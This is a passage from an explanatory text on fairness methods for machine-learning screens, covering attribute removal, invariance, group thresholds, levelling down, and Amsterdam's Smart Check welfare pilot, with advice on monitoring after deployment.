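Jones and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is. They call removal effective if an ordinary network's Z contains information about the attribute and the treated network's Z contains none. They call it harmless if, on the data where the network is used, the treated Z is as informative about the label as the full input. Removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the network is used on data with the same distribution as the training data.

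The reasoning assumes ideal training, in which an ordinary network keeps whatever helps to predict the label and discards the rest. If a version of Z without age were as informative about suitability as the whole application, age would add nothing to the predictions, and the ordinary network would already have discarded it. So if the ordinary Z does contain age, then age was improving the predictions, and removing it makes them worse.

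Real networks fall short of this ideal because simplicity bias can lead them to learn a shortcut they don't need. Jones and colleagues accept that removal might help a network that has too little data or training, but they doubt that this benefit matters for large networks trained on large datasets. It may well matter for an employer that has only 2,000 records to train on.

Removal can also help if the correlation disappears once the network is in use. In the earlier example, a CV twice as common among suitable applicants gave a younger applicant a 67% chance of being suitable and an older one 46%. A network that ignored age would give both 57%. That is correct if next year's applicants have a base rate of 40% in both groups, but if the base rates stay at 50% and 30%, it is too low for younger applicants and too high for older ones.

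Jones and colleagues tested their theory in 660 training runs on 11 pairings of a medical dataset with an attribute, such as age split at 60. They had already ranked these pairings by how easily a network could detect the attribute. When they trained and tested on unaltered images, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 pairings.

They then damaged one group's training data by blurring, deleting or relabelling as healthy half of its images showing disease, and tested on undamaged images. Removing group information clearly improved accuracy for the damaged group only when the images were blurred and a network could easily tell the two groups apart. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it lowered accuracy for both, whatever the damage. A class-conditional version of the method followed the same pattern.

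This damage was artificial. Jones and colleagues note that a realistic test would need biased training data and unbiased test data, and that anyone who had unbiased data could train on it.

### What each kind of invariance guarantees

These results mostly concern marginal invariance, which makes whole groups match. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with class-conditional invariance, which makes groups match only among people with the same recorded outcome.

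| | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
| Rules out, when base rates differ | Equalized odds and calibration within groups | Demographic parity and calibration within groups |
| If base rates later change | May no longer hold | Still holds |

The second row follows from the impossibility theorems and applies to any network whose scores are informative but imperfect. The last row assumes that suitable people in each group continue to resemble earlier suitable people in that group, and likewise for unsuitable people.

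Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration because the network has to give all applicants with the same value of Z the same score, even when the younger ones are more likely to be suitable. If a value of Z is as informative as the CV above, 67% of the younger applicants with that value are suitable, compared with 46% of the older ones.

It can also hide differences that an employer cares about. If 60% of suitable older applicants could lead a team, compared with 30% of suitable younger ones, a Z that recorded this ability accurately would be distributed differently in the two groups, so training would have to discard or distort that information. Parikh and colleagues make the same point about disease severity among patients who all have the disease.

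Because the age groups differ in suitability, marginal invariance requires the network to shift people's values of Z according to their age so that the distributions match. Two applicants with equal skills can then get different scores because one is older. Parikh and colleagues warn that this can amount to disparate treatment, and their networks showed signs of it on credit data from Taiwan. Training for marginal invariance made probes worse at identifying sex among borrowers in general, but better at it among borrowers with the same repayment outcome.

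### The 1,860 runs

Parikh and colleagues ran 1,800 experiments on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. The tabular datasets were a Dutch census, statistics on US communities, the Taiwanese credit records, Adult and COMPAS. The X-ray tasks were detecting fluid in the lungs and detecting an enlarged heart. Their main method, Fair Normalizing Flows, estimates each group's distribution and trains the network to bring the distributions together.

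They also varied the base rates. For their main results, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, this reduced women's base rate from 33% to 20%, while men's stayed at 62%. Each cell in the table below gives the figures for an ordinary network, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. The equalized-odds gap measures how much error rates differ between groups.

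| Data | Attribute | AUC | Equalized-odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | Sex | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| US communities | Racial composition | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | Sex | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| X-rays, fluid in lungs | Sex | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
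| X-rays, enlarged heart | Sex | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance reduced the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 1, but the equalized-odds gap grew from 5 points to 31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional invariance kept the AUC at 0.89 and the equalized-odds gap at 3 points, but left a 27-point gap in selection rates. The same conflict appeared at the natural base rates, without deleting half of the positive examples, where marginal invariance gave an AUC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 27 points.

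This loss is much larger than the theoretical minimum. At the natural base rates, the two groups' error rates added up to 70 points under marginal invariance, while the minimum is about 29. Part of the excess came from matching the whole of Z. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the final scores, selection rates were just as close and the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71, so roughly half of the fall from 0.90 was unnecessary for equal selection rates. The equalized-odds gap was still 26 points.

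Marginal invariance made error rates more equal in some cases, narrowing the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. For fluid in the lungs, the gap was 10.2 points in the ordinary network and 8.8, 1.9 and 4.8 points as the weight on invariance increased. The ordinary network's selection rates probably differed between groups by more than the base rates could explain, so increasing the weight first removed this excess and then brought the rates too close together. At the middle weight, marginal invariance did about as well as the strongest class-conditional version, which left a gap of 1.6 points.

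The results also depend on the threshold. On the Adult data, marginal invariance raised the equalized-odds gap from 28 points to 40 at a threshold tuned on validation data, but lowered it from 39 points to 6 at a threshold of 0.5, because the marginally invariant network then selected few people in either group. The poor class-conditional result for US communities is unreliable because one category had fewer than 80 test cases and the result varied widely between runs.

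Parikh and colleagues also trained networks on data with equal base rates and tested them as the base rates moved apart. The marginally invariant network's selection gap grew from 2 points to 19. The class-conditional network's equalized-odds gap fell from 5 points to 3, while its selection gap grew from 1 point to 32. An employer that relied on marginal invariance would need to recheck it whenever the mix of applicants changed.

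No method removed the attribute completely. Probes could still identify it in networks trained for marginal invariance, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular datasets and above 0.6 on the X-rays. Adversarial training on X-rays left the patient's sex almost fully readable, with a probe AUC of 0.95, although the equalized-odds gaps were only 3 to 4 points. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the benefits reported for invariance came from networks that, like these, had not achieved it.

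The paper concedes that its experiments cover only classification and that the differences in base rates were partly artificial. It also accepts that a weaker push towards invariance can give a better balance than full invariance. Marginal invariance may be reasonable when base rates are nearly equal, and it may help when nobody has labels for the population on which the network will be used. The paper also reports that ordinary networks encode more about sex or race than accurate prediction requires, and it supports removing that surplus.

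None of these runs used age as the protected attribute. The guarantees and conflicts hold for any attribute, but the size of the losses may be different for age, which is closely tied to experience.

### When the records are wrong

All of these losses are measured against recorded labels. If unfair ratings explain the whole 20-point difference between the employer's base rates, a perfect screen would pass half of each age group and satisfy demographic parity, but its decisions about 200 older people would be counted as mistakes when compared with the records. If unfair ratings explain half of the difference, the floor on mistakes about people's real performance is 10 points instead of 20.

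In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask whether a fairness constraint can help training on biased data find the truly best classifier. They assume that the groups have the same true base rate and are equally hard to predict, and that suitable members of the disadvantaged group are mislabelled or missing from the records at random. Under both kinds of bias, training with equal opportunity finds the best classifier if the disadvantaged group is not too large and outcomes are not too noisy.

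Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in each age group have the skills to do a job well, but managers gave poor ratings to 300 of the 500 skilled older people. Judged by these ratings, passing the skilled older people makes 300 mistakes and rejecting them makes only 200, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects every older person. Under equal opportunity, the classifier could reject every older person only if it also rejected the skilled younger people, which would add 500 mistakes. The remaining option with the fewest mistakes is to pass all the skilled people in both groups.

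Equalized odds would forbid this correct screen because the screen passes 300 of the 800 older people recorded as unsuitable and none of the younger people recorded as unsuitable. Class-conditional invariance relies on the same ratings, so it has the same flaw.

The correct screen passes half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, and by the same arithmetic it is the best choice under that constraint. Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias, but their argument works only when people are missing from the records. If half of the suitable older people were missing, the correct screen would pass 250 of the remaining 750, or a third, compared with half of the younger group. It would then violate demographic parity but still satisfy equalized odds.

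Marginal invariance is therefore easier to defend if managers have underrated older workers, while class-conditional invariance is easier to defend if the company hired too few good older workers. An employer can't tell from its records which happened. Experiments have also not yet supported the argument for marginal invariance. When Jones and colleagues relabelled half of one group's diseased images as healthy, removing information about the group brought little benefit on correctly labelled test images.

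Correcting biased labels doesn't require an invariant Z. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows that, on such data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity applies a separate threshold to each group.

An employer may also want equal selection rates for their own sake, even if its records are accurate. If older people are shut out of jobs across an industry, the employer may accept 72 extra mistakes among 2,000 applicants to equalise the rates. But equal selection rates at one threshold are a much weaker requirement than an identical distribution of Z. The stronger requirement makes sense mainly for an organisation that shares Z with others.

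## Adjusting decisions instead, and checking them after deployment

An employer that doesn't share its network doesn't need to remove age from Z. It can leave the network unchanged and adjust the rule that turns scores into decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, showed how to do this for any trained classifier, given data on its outputs, the true outcomes and each person's group.

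### A separate threshold for each group

In the scores used so far, 220 older applicants share a score of 0.2, and 44 of them are suitable. Suppose a finer version of the score gives 0.25 to 120 of them, of whom 30 are suitable, and 0.14 to the other 100, of whom 14 are suitable. The employer keeps its threshold of 0.5 for applicants under 40 and lowers it to 0.2 for those aged 40 or over.

| | Under 40, threshold 0.5 | 40 or over, threshold 0.5 | 40 or over, threshold 0.2 |
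|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people who pass | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Unsuitable people who pass | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 | 230 of 700 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% | 54% |

Both groups now pass at the same rate, and total mistakes rise from 400 to 460. The screen no longer satisfies equalized odds, because suitable and unsuitable older applicants are both more likely to pass than their younger counterparts. A threshold of 0.2 implies that missing a suitable older applicant is four times as bad as passing an unsuitable one, while the two mistakes still count equally for younger applicants.

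An employer that wanted equal opportunity would instead choose thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate. Equalized odds is harder because one threshold per group has to match both the true and false positive rates. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and the pairs form the group's ROC curve. The employer needs a pair that both groups can reach. If the screen predicts better for one group, that group's curve is higher, and the employer may have to make some decisions for that group at random to bring its rates down to the other group's curve.

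*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes a version that needs only the screen's decisions, not its scores. Each person passes with a probability that depends on their group and the original decision. For example, after the employer corrects the managers' poor ratings of 100 good older workers, the original screen has a true positive rate of 65% for the older group and 80% for the younger one, and a false positive rate of 20% for both. The adjustment that equalizes these rates with the fewest mistakes rejects a random 20% of the younger people who had passed and passes a random 5% of those who had failed. This lowers the younger group's true positive rate to 65% and keeps its false positive rate at 20%, but no older applicant benefits. Total mistakes rise from 460 to 535.

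Hardt, Price and Srebro see a benefit in shifting the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can improve the predictions. In this example, the employer loses 75 suitable younger people until it improves its predictions for older ones. But those 75 people also lose their chance of a job, and they can't improve the screen.

### How thresholds compare with retraining

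Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether a method this simple is worse than building fairness into training, as many researchers had assumed. They compared 11,000 models, most of which used US census records to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models of four standard types, alone or combined with five fairness methods.

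Cruz and Hardt identified two reasons why earlier comparisons had been unfair to threshold adjustment. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal across groups, while the competing methods left a gap and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also sometimes started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt undid each method's fairness adjustment by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to produce every size of gap, in steps of one percentage point.

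On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. A method that tries to hide group membership in the representation could achieve small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. Another method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Allowing a small gap could also remove the need for random decisions. In one example, a tolerance of 5 points was enough.

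Training-time fairness methods were still useful on three of the five main census tasks, where the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with one. A developer can therefore try these methods to get better scores, then set the thresholds separately.

Theory supports the result. If scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's probability of the outcome, adjusting thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Models for tabular data probably produce such scores, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, so their result may not hold for a network that reads whole CVs.

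### Networks that infer the group anyway

To apply separate thresholds, an employer must use each applicant's group when making the decision. US law restricts this for sex and race, and European law restricts it for sex, race and age. Developers have therefore looked for methods that use the attribute only during training and produce a classifier that never receives it.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue that such methods bring back different treatment indirectly. If other features reveal the group, a network can raise or lower scores according to those features. If they reveal it only partly, the network also treats members of the same group differently. Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example in which some of these methods equalize outcomes for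 women and men by giving weight to irrelevant proxies such as hair length. This would help men with long hair but not women with short hair.

A hiring screen could do the same with graduation year. Suppose that, after training for equal selection rates, it adds points for an early graduation year. A 52-year-old who graduated at 22 gets the points, but one who graduated at 45 does not, although the adjustment was meant for both. Thresholds based on actual age would treat them alike. Lipton and colleagues also found that training of this kind generally gives up more accuracy than necessary for a given reduction in the gap.

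In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) looked for this behaviour in large image networks. They trained networks to recognise attributes in the CelebA photographs, with a penalty on the gap in average scores between groups, and then trained a linear probe to recover the protected attribute from each network's representation. In 71 of 72 combinations of target and protected attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover. In a network trained to predict attractiveness, the penalty made the decisions less dependent on gender, but the probe's accuracy in identifying gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

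They then built a network that used gender openly. It had two outputs, f for attractiveness and g for gender, and its final score was

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

where a₁ sets how much the score depends on perceived gender. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this network reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as closely as retraining the penalised network from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues could then replace a person's value of g with the typical value for the other gender. For the networks with the smallest gaps, this changed the decision for up to 30% of people, whereas retraining alone changed about 7%.

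This is strong evidence that the penalty worked largely by treating women and men differently. It doesn't show which individuals were affected, because retrained networks also disagree with one another. The effect was small where the penalty had barely narrowed the gap, as with smiling. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the effect in networks trained to remove the attribute from Z, at least in the final representation.

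Lohaus and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks probably commit disparate treatment, and that legislators should change the law to allow such methods. This is their legal argument, not a court's ruling. If they are right, an employer that hides a group adjustment inside a network gains no legal protection and can no longer see how large the adjustment is. Making the adjustment openly, with the two-output network, also worked more reliably. When they required an 80% cut in the gap, that network achieved it for all eight attributes they compared, while the penalty did so for only one.

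### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Philosophers call the second outcome levelling down. The lottery that rejected 75 suitable younger people is an example.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can relabel some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but requires extra scans. A gap between the groups may remain when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms. The developers can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but this leaves more of those patients' cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

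Levelling down is common because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness definition. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have uncertain cases, so the most accurate way to close the gap between their rates is to raise one and lower the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. They also point out that developers often report only the gap, which hides whether anyone became worse off.

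Some fairness methods make every group worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of methods on CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on gaps between groups. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for the group that was already worse off. Once a large network has memorised its training images, it makes few errors on them, so a penalty on unequal error rates has little to correct. A method can still shrink the gap on new images by pushing the network towards random guessing.

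Zietlow and colleagues had more success with artificial training images. One version of their method repeatedly checked which group the network performed worst on and generated more images of that group. With four groups, defined by gender and the attribute to be recognised, it raised the worst-off group's average accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller experiment with only women and men as groups, accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worse-off group, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the more accurate network.

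They recommend judging a classifier by its error rate for the worst-served group and collecting more data on that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For example, an employer with corrected ratings might require that at least 80% of suitable people in each age group pass, which would mean passing 60 more suitable older people. If a third of the next-best older applicants were suitable, the employer would have to pass 180 more people, 120 of them unsuitable. Total mistakes would rise by 60, compared with 75 under the lottery, and no younger applicant would fail because of the change. However, the older group's false positive rate would double to 40%, so the screen would violate equalized odds.

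The objection to levelling down is strongest in medicine, where detecting one patient's cancer doesn't usually prevent a doctor from detecting another's. But jobs are limited, and if the employer can interview only 880 people, it must pass fewer younger applicants to pass more older ones. The younger group's loss then makes the older group's gain possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that bring the other group no gain.

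### Moving a classifier to a new setting

Medical imaging networks can sometimes close a gap in error rates between groups without losing overall accuracy, at least on data from where they were trained. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives. When an ordinary network was used to detect enlarged hearts, the share of cases it missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training and a method that focuses on the worst-served group could close that gap while keeping overall performance similar. But for some tasks, fairer networks had less well calibrated scores and lower precision.

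Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but the fairest networks in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a protected attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere reached 0.98, but it was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five.

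In another test, they trained a network on the Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients, then used it in Boston. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy. The false positive rates for women and men were almost equal in California, but in Boston they rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer who has data from only one hospital therefore can't simply choose the network with the smallest gap there. In 42 tests on outside data, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by choosing the network whose representation revealed least about the protected attribute. This fits Jones and colleagues' argument that removing group information can be harmless only if the network is used on data that differ from its training data. The result doesn't show that removing all group information would be better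 still, since some of Parikh and colleagues' X-ray networks had small gaps while still revealing the patient's sex.

Accuracy can also drop in a new setting. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of performance at different clinical sites, reports that on outside data, models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. It calls local testing essential before clinical use.

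Group thresholds need rechecking for the same reason. Suppose the employer keeps its threshold of 0.2 for older applicants, but next year 40% of them are suitable instead of 30%. If suitable and unsuitable people score as they did before, about 56% of the older group will pass, compared with 50% of the younger group. The threshold that equalized selection rates one year would then produce a gap in the opposite direction the next.

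### Amsterdam's welfare model

A reversal of this kind occurred in Amsterdam with Smart Check, a program that selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrongly flagged person could suffer even if the city later paid the benefit. The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, which published its findings with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* in June 2025.

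Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

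In a first test on past applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Dutch applicants fared worse on a different measure, the share of flagged people who had done nothing that warranted investigation, which was 40% for the Dutch and 33% for the non-Dutch.

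The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, this nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. The reweighting also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tried to correct.

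The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas in the first test it had wrongly flagged men more often. The model also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

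The low threshold probably explains some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, and the published accounts give no margins of error. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 2-point gap would be smaller than its margin of error of about 3 points.

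In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some team members had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultant. The city went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, although its own analysis had found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

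The city had looked for bias before launch, corrected what it found and tested again on live cases. These checks led it to end the pilot after a few months, which limited the harm. But in March 2022, a group of welfare recipients and their advocates who advised the city had called for it to stop the project. They argued that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that balancing the errors better would not have answered.

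### What to monitor and when to stop

Yang and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of a deployed medical model's performance, overall and for each group. An employer can start with selection rates, which it knows as soon as it makes its decisions, and should record them for each combination of age group and sex. It should also track the mix of applicants and the distribution of scores in each group, since a change in either can be a sign that the old thresholds no longer fit.

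Error rates take longer to measure because managers may need a year to judge a new employee, and finding out whether rejected applicants would have done well requires trials or work tests. The employer should report each group's actual rates alongside the gaps between groups, to show whether a gap narrowed only because the better-off group was treated worse (levelling down).

How often to check depends on how many people apply. With 100 applicants a month in each age group, the employer would have a good chance of detecting a 12-point gap in selection rates after three months. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,560 people per group, or nearly 16 months. Monthly checks can still catch a sudden failure, but 12 independent checks at the usual 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The employer should therefore confirm any alarm on the next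 batch of applicants. It should also run a full check whenever the vendor updates the network, and before using the screen for a new kind of job or in another country.

The employer should set its limits before launch, when it has less reason to excuse a bad result. It might investigate if the ratio of selection rates falls below 0.80, and suspend the screen if a confirmed gap persists after correction and can't be justified by the needs of the job. It might also suspend the screen if the share of suitable people who pass falls below an agreed level in any group. The employer should withdraw a screen that is no more accurate than the process it replaced, even if its errors are evenly spread, because it hasn't delivered the benefit that justified the risk. It should also withdraw a screen if it can't obtain the data to check it.

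Suspending an automated screen returns the decisions to people, who may be biased too. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. An employer can keep such a comparison by having recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, and measuring their decisions the same way as the screen's.
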